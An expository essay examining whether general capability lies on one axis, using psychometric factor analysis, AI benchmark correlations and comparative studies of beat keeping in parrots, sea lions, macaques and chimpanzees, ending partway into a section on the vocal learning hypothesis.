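# Is General Capability One-Dimensional? Specialised Abilities in Animals, People and AI Systems

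## What it means for capability to lie on a single axis

People often speak of minds as more or less capable overall, as though every animal, person and AI system had a place on one scale. Psychologists have argued over this idea, which they call general intelligence, since 1904. Biologists ask the same question about whole species, and AI researchers now fit single capability scores to language models. Many people also expect bigger brains or bigger models to rank higher.

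Some abilities are hard to place on a single axis. A sulphur-crested cockatoo called Snowball could bob its head to the beat of a song and, in short bouts, stay on the beat when experimenters changed the song's tempo. Patel (2024), in *Beat-based dancing to music has evolutionary foundations in advanced vocal learning*, points out that nobody has reported a chimpanzee or a bonobo doing this spontaneously. Yet people have raised many of these apes, and an ape's brain is much closer to a human's in size and gross anatomy than a bird's is. How strongly this counts against a single axis depends on what exactly is meant by one.

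### Three claims under one name

The single-axis view is the claim that one number per animal, person or AI system predicts most of how well it does across tasks. *AI Cartography* (2026), a study of how AI benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI models) relate to one another, sets out the extreme version as an equation. In simplified form:

score of system *i* on test *j* = λⱼ × gᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here gᵢ is the single number for system *i*, the loading λⱼ is how strongly test *j* depends on that number, and εᵢⱼ is the remainder, which is uncorrelated across tests. At the opposite extreme, each benchmark measures a separate ability, and no two benchmarks are correlated. Most working positions fall between these extremes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), for instance, fits a single number to each AI model and finds that it predicts benchmark scores well, but acknowledges that one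 number cannot fully describe what a model can do.

The single-axis view can mean any of three claims. The *correlation claim* is that whoever does well on one test tends to do well on the others. The *common-cause claim* is that this happens because one underlying property affects performance on all the tests. The *scale claim* adds that this property grows with scale, meaning brain size or neuron number in animals, and parameters, data and training compute in AI systems. The scale claim presupposes a common cause, and a common cause would produce correlations. Much loose talk about general intelligence wrongly reverses these inferences, treating correlations as proof of a common cause, or a common cause as proof that capability grows with scale.

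Researchers have inferred causes from correlations between abilities since the field began. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, compared the rankings of 22 preparatory-school boys, all taking music lessons, on six measures: Classics, French, English, mathematics, telling apart two nearly identical tones, and musical talent. All fifteen correlations between the measures were positive, ranging from 0.40 to 0.83. Oddly, musical talent correlated more strongly with Classics (0.63) than with telling tones apart (0.40). Spearman concluded that different intellectual activities correlate because they all draw on "some common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)". The words in parentheses matter because a group of functions is not one cause. Even by Spearman's own estimate, after correcting for measurement error, the common function accounted for only about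 half of the differences in musical talent, compared with 99% for Classics.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical regularity in a table of scores, from psychological *g*, a real capacity inside the individual that explains the regularity. Several theories of human intelligence accept the regularity but deny the capacity, explaining the correlations between scores by many overlapping or mutually reinforcing processes.

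### The statistics

A correlation, written *r*, measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Each score is first converted to standard units by subtracting the test's average and dividing by its standard deviation. The correlation is the average, across individuals, of the product of their two converted scores. It ranges from −1 to 1. At 0, a high score on one test gives no reason to expect a high or low score on the other.

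A battery of tests shows a positive manifold when every pair of tests has a correlation above zero. The general factor, or *g*, is a statistical summary of what the tests share. Researchers extract it in two main ways. Factor analysis starts from an equation like the one above and estimates a hidden variable that would produce the observed correlations. Principal component analysis assumes no hidden variable. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance, called the first principal component, then the next-best sum uncorrelated with it, and so on until there are as many components as tests. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, likewise distinguishes factor analysis, which posits a causal model, from principal component analysis, which is purely a way of condensing data.

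Each component's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it captures. With scores in standard units, every test has a variance of 1, so the eigenvalues for K tests add up to K. The first eigenvalue can range from 1, when the tests have nothing in common and every eigenvalue is 1, to K, when the tests all measure exactly the same thing and the other eigenvalues are zero.

Effective dimensionality condenses the whole list of eigenvalues into one count of independent directions:

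effective dimensionality = (sum of eigenvalues)² / (sum of squared eigenvalues)

This index runs from 1, when all the tests are perfectly correlated, to K, when none of them are correlated. Del Giudice reviews several such indices and classes this one as conservative because it gives extra weight to the large eigenvalues. An alternative based on Shannon entropy usually gives a higher value.

### A worked example

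If three tests, A, B and C, each have a variance of 1 and every pair correlates at 0.5, then by symmetry the first principal component weights them equally. The variance of A + B + C is 6, with 3 from the tests themselves and 3 from the correlations (three pairs, each counted twice, at 0.5). By convention the squared weights add up to 1, so the sum is divided by √3 and its variance by 3, which gives a first eigenvalue of 2. The total variance of the three tests is 3, so the other two components share the remaining 1 equally, at 0.5 each.

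The first component therefore accounts for 2/3, or 67%, of the variance. The effective dimensionality is 3² / (2² + 0.5² + 0.5²) = 9 / 4.5 = 2.0.

Adding a fourth test, D, that correlates with none of the others produces a separate component with an eigenvalue of 1, so the list becomes 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5. The first component's share drops to 50% and effective dimensionality rises to 16 / 5.5, or about 2.9. The first component is still the equally weighted sum of A, B and C, with a weight of zero on D, so even a perfectly precise general factor score doesn't help predict how an individual will do on D. A researcher who used only A, B and C would have found a respectable general factor and no sign of the separate ability that D measures.

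One might hope that a large battery would give the game away. It gives away less than one would like. Suppose ten tests all correlate at 0.8, and then add a single unrelated one:

| Battery | Eigenvalues | First component's share | Effective dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tests, all correlating at 0.5 | 2, 0.5, 0.5 | 67% | 2.0 |
| The same, plus one unrelated test | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 2.9 |
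| Ten tests, all correlating at 0.8 | 8.2, then 0.2 nine times | 82% | 1.5 |
| The same, plus one unrelated test | 8.2, 1, then 0.2 nine times | 75% | 1.8 |

A share of 75% still looks like a dominant general factor, and the factor is dominant for ten of the eleven tests. But interpreting the figure as "one number captures three quarters of what this system can do" is completely wrong for the eleventh test. It also assumes that the battery fairly samples everything worth testing, which can't be established from eigenvalues.

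Effective dimensionality counts the variation specific to each test as well as the variation the tests share, so a value of 2.0 for A, B and C does not mean that they tap two abilities. One common cause plus some test-specific variation could produce their correlations. Under the one-factor equation, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so a loading of 0.71 on each test reproduces the correlations of 0.5 exactly, to rounding. Test-specific variation includes measurement error, which means that noisy tests raise effective dimensionality. Small samples lower it, as Del Giudice shows, and the bias gets worse as the number of individuals approaches the number of tests. This is a concern for AI, where Krakauer could find complete scores on five common benchmarks for only 19 models.

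The choice of method also affects the numbers, so two papers can report different strengths for "the general factor" without disagreeing about any data. In the one-factor account of A, B and C, *g* explains half the variance of each test, and therefore 50% of the total. The first principal component explains 67% of the variance in the same table, because it is a weighted sum of the tests and includes some of the variance specific to each.

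### Three populations

A correlation between two tests describes how differences in scores on one are related to differences in scores on the other across a population, so it is undefined for a single animal or AI model. Researchers test the single-axis view in three kinds of population: individuals of one species, different species, and AI models.

A correlation found among individuals of one species may not hold across species. In an invented example, three animals of one species score 1, 2 and 3 on a memory test and 7, 8 and 9 on a singing test. Three animals of another species score 7, 8 and 9 on memory and 1, 2 and 3 on singing. Within each species the correlation is a perfect 1, perhaps because some animals are healthier than others. Across all six animals it is −0.86. Both figures are correct, but the first describes differences among members of a species, while the second mostly reflects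 the difference between the two species. *Linking cognition to ecology in wild sympatric mouse lemur species* (2021) makes this distinction by reporting two factor analyses that pool animals from two lemur species and further analyses for each species separately.

If every member of a species fails a test, the scores have no variance, and their correlation with any other test is undefined because the formula divides by zero. So if chimpanzees all lack some ability, no battery of tests given only to chimpanzees, however large, will show its absence as a departure from the general factor. The gap becomes visible only when chimpanzees are compared with another species. However, species comparisons typically use species averages, and *An intraspecific appraisal of the social intelligence hypothesis* (2018) criticises them for often disregarding the variation between individuals as noise.

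A general factor may have different causes in different species. Researchers have reported one in humans, other primates, mice, dogs and some birds, typically accounting for around 40% of the variation in performance. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* (2018) collects these reports and says it is unclear whether similar mechanisms lie behind them. The factor might depend more on associative learning in other animals and more on rule-following in people.

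AI models are the most unusual of the three populations. Human test-takers come from a natural population that nobody designed to do well on the tests, whereas AI developers build each model to improve on earlier ones, train it on text that overlaps heavily with what other developers use, and often know in advance which benchmarks it will face. Krakauer explains how each of these facts could raise the correlations. In particular, if a table mixes old and new models, the early ones will do badly at everything and the late ones well at everything, which is enough on its own to create a strong first component. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that the first component explains 79.4% of the variance for frontier AI models. Krakauer gives 40–60% as typical for people, but the difference doesn't show that AI models are more general than humans, because the tests, the spread of ability among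 the test-takers and the reasons for that spread all differ.

One can ask how general a single system is without reference to any population. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, define two measures, capability and generality, from how one agent's successes are distributed over tasks of increasing difficulty. By this definition, a fully general agent succeeds at every kind of task up to some level of difficulty and fails beyond it, so even a weak agent can be general. This requires a measure of difficulty that holds across very different tasks, and it is far from obvious how to compare the difficulty of following a drum beat with that of solving an equation.

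### What a dissociation can show

The cockatoo and the chimpanzee are part of a different kind of argument, based on particular cases. A dissociation is a case in which one ability is present or spared while another is absent or impaired. If a species can do X but not Y, that single dissociation is consistent with a single axis, because Y may simply be harder and the species may be only far enough up the scale to do X. A double dissociation adds the reverse case, another species that can do Y but not X. If performance on both tasks rises with one underlying number, the two cases cannot both occur, because X would have to be both easier and harder than Y. Unless the result is due to measurement noise, at least two numbers are needed. A double dissociation does not show that X and Y each have their own machinery in the brain, although people sometimes read it that way.

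Snowball's dancing alone therefore does not rule out a single axis. A defender of the axis could say that keeping a beat is hard and that cockatoos rank above chimpanzees. Ruling out that reply would require a task at which chimpanzees succeed and cockatoos fail. The scale claim is easier to refute, because brain size fixes the ranking before anyone runs a test. It puts chimpanzees above cockatoos, so even one task on which cockatoos do better counts against it, if the result is real.

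None of this does much to weaken the correlation claim. Spearman noted that the best musician in the school was "far from standing high intellectually" and saw no contradiction, since a correlation describes a tendency and allows exceptions. One cockatoo cannot refute a claim about most abilities in most species, but it can show that the general score is a poor guide to a particular ability, as with test D in the worked example.

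The argument also requires that the failure reflect a missing ability. Háden and Honing (2026), in *Critical Review on the Development and Evolution of Beat Perception*, warn that an animal may sense a beat but lack the motor capacity to move with it, and that researchers have examined very few species so far. A chimpanzee that sits still through a song may still sense the beat. Its stillness is evidence of a missing ability only if researchers tested it with sounds it attends to, a movement it can make and a reason to make it.

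## Behavioural experiments on which animals can keep a beat

Researchers disagree about whether particular animals can keep a beat, in several cases because they disagree about what counts as a fair test.

### What an animal has to do

Experiments with metronomes test less than experiments with songs do, because every click of a metronome is a beat and an animal can move in time without having to find the beat. In music, some beats fall in silence and many notes fall between beats, so the listener has to work out where the beat is. *Rhythmic cognition in humans and animals* (Fitch, 2013) calls this step pulse extraction and describes it as an inference, since the pulse is not explicitly present in the sound.

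The animal also has to predict the beat instead of reacting to it. People who tap along with a metronome land within a few tens of milliseconds of each click, often slightly early. Someone who waited for each click and then responded would be a few hundred milliseconds late. Patel (2014), in *The Evolutionary Biology of Musical Rhythm*, adds that the animal must be able to synchronise at a range of tempos. Adults can do this when the beats are about 300 to 900 milliseconds apart, or roughly 67 to 200 beats per minute (bpm). The animal must also be able to respond to sound with a silent movement, such as a head bob, and not just with a sound of its own.

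Researchers measure alignment with the phase angle:

phase angle = 360° × (time of movement − time of nearest beat) / (time between beats)

At 120 bpm the beats are 500 milliseconds apart, so a movement that comes 50 milliseconds early has a phase angle of −36°, and a movement halfway between two beats is at 180°. To summarise a trial, researchers draw each movement as an arrow of length 1 pointing in the direction of its phase angle, and average the arrows. The direction of the average arrow is the mean phase. Its length, the vector length, is 1 if every movement fell at the same phase and close to 0 if the movements were spread evenly around the circle. Neither number is enough alone; for instance, an animal that always moved exactly halfway between beats would have a vector length of 1 even though it never moved on the beat.

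Matching the tempo of music is a weaker achievement than staying in phase with its beat. An animal that bobs its head at 126 bpm to a song at 120 bpm has nearly matched the tempo, but it gains a whole beat on the music every ten seconds, and its phase angle moves through a full circle in that time. For a second or two in each ten-second cycle it will look perfectly in time, so a short video clip can make it seem to be keeping the beat.

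Another risk is that the animal is copying someone's movements rather than following the beat. Pairs of Japanese macaques synchronise their arm movements when they face each other, but Merchant and Honing (2014) note in *Are non-human primates capable of rhythmic entrainment?* that this depended largely on what each monkey could see of the other, and that the sounds of the tapping had little influence. A parrot dancing opposite its nodding owner could also be following what it sees, so the experimenter has to keep still or stay out of sight.

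Fireflies flash together and crickets chirp together with great precision. Patel excludes them partly because fireflies can only synchronise within a narrow range of tempos around their own flashing rate. Cook, Hood and colleagues (2025), in *Sensorimotor synchronization to rhythm in an experienced sea lion*, instead credit some insects with a precision and tempo range that rival those of humans. They say these insects differ in responding only to a few specific signals and, in the right circumstances, being unable to stop themselves from responding. This seems the better distinction because it doesn't depend on how wide a range of tempos counts as flexible, and it captures what is unusual about people, who can move or not move to almost any sound with a pulse.

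### Parrots

The first experimental evidence of an animal keeping a musical beat came from a cockatoo named Snowball. In *Experimental Evidence for Synchronization to a Musical Beat in a Nonhuman Animal*, Patel, Iversen and colleagues (2009) sped up and slowed down a song he danced to, originally 108.7 bpm. Snowball showed synchrony at nine tempos, from 10% slower to 20% faster than the original (about 98 to 130 bpm).

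Patel later reported that Snowball's synchronised bouts had a median length of 16 head bobs, or about nine seconds at the original tempo. During these bouts, Snowball's bobs averaged close to 0° from the beat. Between bouts, he bobbed rhythmically but out of time for longer stretches, drifting towards about 126 bpm.

That preferred pace of 126 bpm lies within the range of tempos the researchers used, so a bird that bobbed at it regardless of the music would sometimes match the beat by accident, especially on the faster versions of the song. To estimate how much synchrony would arise by chance, the researchers ran a permutation test, which repeatedly breaks the link between movement and music, for example by pairing the bobs from one trial with the beats from another. Snowball synchronised far more than chance would plausibly produce.

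Snowball meets the criteria, but only in episodes, whereas an adult human can stay on the beat for a whole song. Patel suggests that young children may be a better comparison, since they probably also go through a stage of keeping time only sporadically, although nobody has yet shown this.

It is less clear how Snowball learned to dance. Pet parrots that dance seem to have learned without formal training, perhaps by watching people, and can now dance without a person to copy. But Snowball's early history is unknown, and his owners may have rewarded him unintentionally.

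Other parrots do this too. In *Spontaneous Motor Entrainment to Music in Multiple Vocal Mimicking Species*, Schachner, Brady and colleagues (2009) found spontaneous synchrony in two parrots, then searched a global video database covering hundreds of species for more cases. The search returned 3,879 videos of supposedly dancing animals, but only 33 showed evidence of moving in time. Those 33 featured 14 species of parrot and one species of elephant, all vocal mimics, even though non-mimics made up more of the database. Schachner also gave nine cotton-top tamarins, which are small monkeys, the same tests as the parrots, and National Geographic's *Alex the parrot and Snowball the cockatoo show that birds can dance* reports that all nine failed.

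The 33 successes are good evidence about parrots, but the thousands of failures are much weaker evidence about other animals, because people don't film animals at random. Snowball was already famous, and his species, the sulphur-crested cockatoo, was heavily represented among the parrots that passed. Searching for "dance" also selects for animals whose movements look like dancing to a human, and would miss a horse trotting or a hen pecking in time. The search found no dancing budgerigars, although budgerigars can synchronise in the laboratory.

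Experimenters have trained budgerigars, which are small parrots, to peck in time with a metronome. The metronome flashed as well as clicked, so the result does not show that the birds could have done it by ear. Nobody has documented a pet budgerigar spontaneously moving to music. One possible reason is size. *Examining the capability for rhythmic synchronization and music production*, a 2023 review of parrot studies, points out that a budgerigar weighs 30–40 grams and Snowball's species about 800. Budgerigars pecking at their own pace moved their heads about every 200 milliseconds, or 300 times a minute. Human dance music may be too slow for them, as one beat every couple of seconds would be for people.

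Liking a rhythm is different from moving to it. Haiduk, Bowling and colleagues (2026), in *Female Budgerigars Attend Equally to Rhythmic Beat or Repetition*, put 13 budgerigars, one at a time, in an aviary with three perches. Landing on one perch started a rhythmic sequence of budgerigar sounds, landing on another started the same sounds with their timing jittered by up to 200 milliseconds, and the third perch was silent. In this first experiment, females tended to stay longest with the rhythmic sounds, though the overall effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Across the whole study, females were drawn as much to a repeating pattern as to a regular beat, while people given a similar choice favoured sounds with a regular beat. So budgerigars can learn to peck in time without favouring a regular beat the way people do.

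### Chimpanzees and rats

Apes have been studied much less. Patel describes the first study of great apes with a metronome, in which researchers trained three chimpanzees to tap rhythmically on a keyboard and then played metronome sounds at three tempos. One chimpanzee synchronised with the metronome at only one of the three tempos, and the others did not synchronise at any. Success at a single tempo is hard to interpret, because even a weak influence from the sound can bring an animal's tapping into time if its natural rate is already close to the metronome's. A captive bonobo also drummed in time with a human experimenter when the experimenter's tempo was near the bonobo's preferred tempo.

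In other experiments, though, chimpanzees swayed and clapped to complex rhythmic sounds, and moved faster when the sounds were faster. But Patel notes that their movements did not line up with the beat, and that they moved the same way when researchers scrambled the rhythms to remove the beat. This looks like excitement that rises with the pace of the sound. It isn't even clearly tempo matching, which would require the animals to move at the same rate as the beat.

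The keyboard experiment tested whether chimpanzees synchronise spontaneously. The metronome was irrelevant to the task, so the chimpanzees had nothing to gain by following it. This makes the experiment a fair test of what they do unprompted, but it provides little evidence about what they could learn. There is still better evidence that chimpanzees can't keep a beat: no one has reported a human-raised ape doing so, although such apes spontaneously imitated other human movements.

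Experiments on rats show why tests of beat keeping should check whether an animal predicts the beat. Researchers who played music to rats found head movements around the times of the beats, which at first looked like beat keeping in an animal that cannot imitate sounds. Patel, following other critics, thinks these were startle responses. The movements were tiny, tended to come immediately after the beat instead of before it, and appeared only in the first session, as one would expect if the rats were getting used to sounds that startled them.

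### Ronan the sea lion

Ronan is a California sea lion who came to a laboratory in Santa Cruz after stranding repeatedly in her first year. Her case is important because researchers documented her training from the beginning, and because California sea lions are not known to imitate sounds. Her ability to keep a beat is therefore hard to reconcile with the vocal learning hypothesis, which holds that only animals able to learn complex sounds can do so.

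Her training started at age three. For about 30 sessions, the trainers played clicks at 80 and 120 bpm and gave her fish when the rate of her head bobs moved closer to the rate of the clicks, but she made little or no progress. They then gave each tempo its own sessions and rewarded her for bobbing exactly on a beat, starting with a single bob and building up to 20 in a row. She learned this in fewer than 30 sessions, over less than two months. After about 25 more sessions with the tempos mixed, she could follow metronomes at tempos she had never heard. Cook and colleagues put the total at no more than 90 sessions over about six months, which they consider unremarkable for laboratory training.

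Music confused Ronan at first, so she needed some further training. In the original 2013 study, the researchers taught her to bob to a disco funk song at 130 bpm and then played it at five new tempos, from 20% slower to 10% faster. She followed all of them, but her timing shifted with tempo. At the fastest tempo her bobs came on average about 90° after the beat, and at the slowest about 60° before it, each roughly a tenth of a second. People stay close to 0° across a similar range, and so did Snowball during his bouts. Patel took this pattern as a sign that Ronan might be synchronising by a different mechanism, one resembling a simple oscillator pulled away from its natural rate.

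Twelve years later, Cook and colleagues tested her again. By then she had taken part in about 700 rhythm sessions. At the four tempos repeated from the original tests, her timing had become 30–50% less variable. The researchers also tested her at two new tempos, 112 and 128 bpm, on either side of the familiar 120, and compared her with ten undergraduates who were not musicians.

Earlier comparisons were flawed because they matched Ronan's bobs, which were 30–40 centimetres from top to bottom, against people's finger taps, and large movements are harder to time. In this comparison, the students made a chopping motion with one arm, about as large as Ronan's bob, and tried to reach the lowest point on each beat. Ronan and the students each did four trials at each tempo.

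| Metronome (bpm) | Ronan's tempo (± standard deviation) | Humans' tempo (± standard deviation) | Ronan's mean phase | Humans' mean phase | Ronan's vector length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 113.1 (± 3.5) | 112.4 (± 6.2) | −34° | −16° | 0.93 |
| 120 | 121.6 (± 3.8) | 119.3 (± 6.2) | −28° | −15° | 0.89 |
| 128 | 129.0 (± 2.9) | 126.2 (± 7.3) | 7° | −21° | 0.88 |

Ronan's clearest advantage was consistency. The intervals between her movements varied less than those of any of the ten students at all three tempos. Her vector length was greater than that of eight students at 112 and 120 bpm and of seven at 128 bpm, and no student beat her on every measure.

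Ronan's phase accuracy was about average at 112 bpm and better than most of the students' at 120 and 128 bpm. Five of the ten students were further from the beat than she was at 112 bpm, seven at 120, and eight at 128. The averages in the table make the students look closer to the beat at 112 and 120 bpm because some moved early and others late, so their errors partly cancel out.

Cook and colleagues describe Ronan's phase as statistically indistinguishable from zero. But their test only distinguishes movements that cluster near the beat from movements scattered at random, so an animal that is reliably 50 milliseconds early, as Ronan was at 112 bpm, passes it easily. They also report that she was closer to perfect synchrony than 98% of simulated human trials. This is hard to reconcile with the average phases at 112 and 120 bpm, which were about −16° for the simulation and further from zero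 for Ronan, at −34° and −28°. The comparison with real students is sounder, and the result is still impressive.

In the new results, she still showed a trace of the 2013 pattern, moving ahead of the beat at the slower tempos and slightly behind it at the fastest. The tendency was much smaller than before, and Cook and colleagues found that it was not statistically significant. They suggest that practice helped, and perhaps also a new ramp that let her swing her head without touching the ground.

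Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about beat keeping in general. All the sounds were metronomes, so neither Ronan nor the students had to extract a pulse from music, and the evidence that Ronan can do so comes from the earlier work. She had also practised this exact movement for years, while the students were new to it. Cook and colleagues reply that the students had moved to music all their lives and did not improve during the experiment. That is a reasonable point, but students who don't improve in a few minutes might still improve over 700 sessions.

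Even so, on a task that people find very easy, one sea lion performed about as well as the ordinary young adults tested, and more consistently than any of the ten. This is hard to reconcile with the view that sea lions rank below humans at every task.

### The dispute over macaques

Macaques are the best-studied primates in this field apart from humans, and for years the results were discouraging. The first study to train any animal to tap with a metronome used rhesus monkeys. Patel reports that each monkey needed more than a year of training and still tapped a few hundred milliseconds after the clicks. *Temporal Processing in Audition*, a 2018 review, puts the lag in this and related work at 100–250 milliseconds. The monkeys were still quicker than when they reacted to a sound, so they must have been anticipating the clicks to some degree.

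An experiment with a visual metronome suggested that the monkeys' training was part of the problem. In *Predictive and tempo-flexible synchronization to a visual metronome in monkeys*, Takeya, Kameda and colleagues (2017) trained monkeys to move their eyes in time with a regular visual signal and rewarded every predictive movement immediately. The monkeys then predicted the signal, generalised to new tempos, and could maintain the tempo internally. They showed both prediction and flexibility, but with sight and eye movements rather than sound and dance.

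In November 2025 a team in Mexico reported that macaques could keep a beat with music. *Monkeys have rhythm* (Rajendran, Prado and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 people with two adult male macaques that already had metronome training. The monkeys earned juice by tapping along to songs whose beats people find easy to follow, at tempos close to those used in their training (Nautilus, *These Monkeys Hint at an Evolutionary Musical Mystery*).

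In one of three experiments, the monkeys tapped to three songs, and the researchers shifted the music by half a beat. An animal that follows the music should shift its taps by half a beat too, while an animal that has only learned how long to wait before tapping and how fast to tap should not. In another, the songs were scrambled, which kept the sounds but disrupted the pulse. In the third, the monkeys could tap freely. Rajendran and colleagues concluded that macaques can synchronise to the beat of real music, and do so spontaneously even when other strategies are open to them.

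The rebuttal came within three months. McBride, Ozaki and colleagues (2026), in *Data show that macaques do not synchronize to a beat*, accept that the data are interesting but reject the conclusion. In other species, they argue, researchers have demonstrated synchrony by showing that movements line up with the downbeat, and the macaques' taps do not. Nor do the macaques show evidence of shifting successfully when the music shifts. Háden and Honing make the same two objections in their review of September 2026. They grant that the macaques matched the tempo of the music, and did so about as well as people did across tempos. But the timing of the monkeys' taps relative to the beat varied much more, and neither animal tapped near 0°. (Honing is an author of both critiques, so they are not independent verdicts.)

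*Manifolds in the Medial Premotor Cortex During Switching From Attending to Tapping*, a 2026 paper from Merchant's laboratory, which did the original work, restates that the monkeys tap consistently to the subjective beat of songs at different tempos, and adds that they choose their own phase for each song. On this reading, a monkey that always taps a third of the way from one beat to the next is still following the beat, whereas the critics require it to tap on the beat.

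Both usages have some support. Fitch counts any stable relation to the pulse as entrainment and reserves "synchronisation" for a phase of 0°. Ronan was a quarter of a cycle late at her fastest tempo in 2013, and many researchers were still willing to describe her as keeping a beat. Human drummers deliberately play slightly ahead of or behind the beat. So a nonzero phase shouldn't automatically disqualify an animal.

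Letting the animal choose its phase makes the claim much harder to test, because music is full of recurring sounds that are not on the beat. A monkey could lock on to one of these without perceiving the pulse that a human listener perceives. The half-beat shift should settle this, but the critics find no clear evidence that the monkeys passed. A defender could answer that the monkeys were free to pick a new phase after the shift, but then it is unclear what result would count as failure. For now, these problems and the greater scatter in the monkeys' timing favour the critics' reading that the two macaques matched the tempo of music but have not been shown to follow its beat.

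The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Rajendran and colleagues propose that species lie along a continuum of beat keeping, depending on how well they can detect a pulse, project it forward in time, prepare a movement for it, and connect all this with reward. Háden and Honing also break the ability into components that different primates have to different degrees. Cockatoos currently rank above macaques on this continuum, but it covers only beat keeping and gives no reason to expect that species would rank the same way on other abilities.

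### Inability or lack of inclination

An animal can show what it is capable of only if it has a suitable movement, a reason to make it and, as Cook and colleagues point out, enough chance to learn.

Ronan's training is the best illustration. If her trainers had given up after the first 30 sessions, they would have documented a sea lion failing to learn to keep a beat despite more coaching than most animals in this literature get. She learned once they changed the rule for giving out fish. Takeya and colleagues found something similar when they rewarded monkeys for each predictive eye movement. Dogs may be an even clearer case. In the sport of canine freestyle, they perform routines to music and show no sign of stepping in time. People often cite this as proof that dogs can't keep a beat, even though trainers usually teach the moves before adding the music and nobody rewards the dogs for putting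 their paws down on the beat.

One could conclude that many animals can keep a beat but most have no reason to. The contrast between the cockatoo and the chimpanzee would then reflect a difference in interest, and someone who thinks general capability is one-dimensional could discount it. Rajendran, quoted about the macaques in Smithsonian Magazine's *These Monkeys Learned to Tap to the Beat of the Backstreet Boys*, stresses that monkeys can acquire the skill through training, which gives this view some support.

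On the present evidence, lack of motivation can't easily explain why macaques keep a beat less well than some parrots. The macaques had extensive training with a reward they wanted, and on the critics' reading they still matched only the tempo. Háden and Honing add that the macaques showed signs of effort and frustration, whereas the human participants needed no training. Some parrots do better without a trainer than the macaques did with one, even though the macaques were the ones being rewarded.

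Cook and colleagues would object that people do need training. Infants and small children are bad at moving to a beat, and they learn to do it reliably only fairly late in childhood, after years of songs, rhymes and musical games. Ronan's training was short by comparison. This argument weakens the contrast between spontaneous humans and trained animals, but it does little to explain why chimpanzees struggle to keep a beat. Apes raised in human homes had some of the same experiences as children, with no reported effect on their timing.

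The more serious limitation is how few animals have been tested. The evidence reviewed here comes from one sea lion, two macaques tapping to music, three chimpanzees with a metronome, and a modest number of parrots. One success is enough to show that a species can do something, which is why Ronan the sea lion matters so much, but a few failures are only weak evidence that a species can't. If 30% of chimpanzees could learn to follow a beat at any tempo, a random sample of three would still include none of them about a third of the time.

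Schmidt and Kaplan (2024), in *Toward a comparative understanding of beat perception and synchronization*, observe that most species capable of vocal learning, the animals that theory singles out as promising, either have not shown beat keeping or have never been tested for it. Nobody knows what proportion of pet parrots dance in time, or what distinguishes the ones that do. The positive results are therefore the firm part of the evidence on the single-axis view. A cockatoo and a sea lion can keep a beat, whatever their rank on other tests. The limited evidence so far suggests that chimpanzees are worse at it, but one well-trained chimpanzee could change that conclusion.

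## The brain circuits behind beat keeping

A cockatoo's brain is much smaller than a chimpanzee's, so if cockatoos are better at keeping a beat, brain size can't be the reason. Neuroscientists have proposed four main explanations. These differ on how widespread the necessary brain circuits are and how they evolved, but none involves overall brain size.

### What the brain has to do

To keep a beat, the brain finds the pulse in the sound, predicts when the next beats will fall, sends each movement command early enough for the movement to land on the beat, and corrects its errors.

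Researchers can test for projection by leaving out beats. Fitch describes a control experiment in which Ronan the sea lion kept bobbing her head on schedule even when some clicks were removed from an otherwise regular track. If each bob had been a slow reaction to the previous click, she would have skipped a bob after each missing click.

Error correction matters because even a slight mismatch in tempo would otherwise carry the animal steadily away from the beat.

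In people, the auditory cortex processes the sound, and the premotor cortex, which includes the supplementary motor area, plans movements. The parietal cortex links the two. The putamen, part of the basal ganglia deep in the brain, helps control movement and forms a loop with the premotor areas. In *Finding the beat*, Merchant, Grahn and colleagues (2015) call the supplementary motor area and the putamen critical nodes of this motor loop, and describe a second loop between motor and auditory areas.

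These regions don't correspond one to one with the four steps. *Phylogenic evolution of beat perception and synchronization* (Huang and Yin, 2023) presents a model assembled from earlier studies. In that model, the putamen helps both to detect a beat and to adjust when the beat changes. Parietal and premotor areas keep the beat going, and the cerebellum regulates the limbs.

### Motor regions in a motionless listener

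When people listen to a beat while lying still in a brain scanner, their premotor areas and basal ganglia are strongly active and interact with auditory cortex. One interpretation is that the brain uses its movement-planning system to time the beat. Patel points out that this system already produces rhythms at suitable rates, since people walk at 80–150 steps per minute. On this view, premotor areas simulate a periodic movement and signal to auditory areas when to expect the next beat.

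The motor activity seen in scans could be a side effect of hearing a beat rather than something that helps people hear it. Patel also cites experiments with magnetic stimulation, which briefly disrupts a small area of the brain. Disrupting the area around the angular gyrus, in the parietal cortex, made people worse at perceiving a beat but not at judging a single time interval. This is good evidence that the parietal link contributes to beat perception, and that perceiving a beat takes more than a general sense of time.

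Macaques have similar motor areas. In *Manifolds in the Medial Premotor Cortex During Switching From Attending to Tapping*, researchers recorded from 2,146 premotor neurons in two monkeys that watched a flashing metronome without moving and then tapped along. While the monkeys watched, the neurons' combined activity traced a repeating loop that grew with successive flashes. When the monkeys began tapping, the activity shifted to a distinct pattern. Macaque motor areas therefore also follow a rhythm before any movement. However, these monkeys had trained extensively and knew they were about to tap, so the growing loops may partly reflect preparation.

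Macaques may differ from people in what they hear. Honing, Merchant and colleagues (2012), in *Rhesus Monkeys (Macaca mulatta) Detect Rhythmic Groups in Music*, measured mismatch negativity, a brain response to unexpected sounds, in two monkeys. The monkeys' brains registered rhythmic groups but not the beat. According to Háden and Honing, sleeping human newborns respond to a missing downbeat (the strong first beat of a pattern), while monkeys respond to it no differently than to other missing sounds. This kind of test doesn't depend on whether an animal is willing to move to music. However, mismatch responses can also come from simpler processes, such as adaptation to repeated sounds. Merchant's laboratory also cites other recordings in which macaques appear to add their own accents to a plain metronome.

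### A by-product of vocal learning

Patel's vocal learning hypothesis, first published in 2006, is based on a similarity between keeping a beat and learning to sing. A young songbird listens to a model, tries to copy it, hears the result and adjusts. Learning this way and moving to a beat both require fast, precise communication between hearing and movement. Patel proposed that the brain circuits for complex vocal learning are necessary for beat keeping, though not sufficient. If he is right, an animal that can't learn complex sounds can't keep a beat, even with training. This prediction was risky because nobody had yet demonstrated beat keeping in any animal other than humans. The dancing parrots reported in 2009 supported it.

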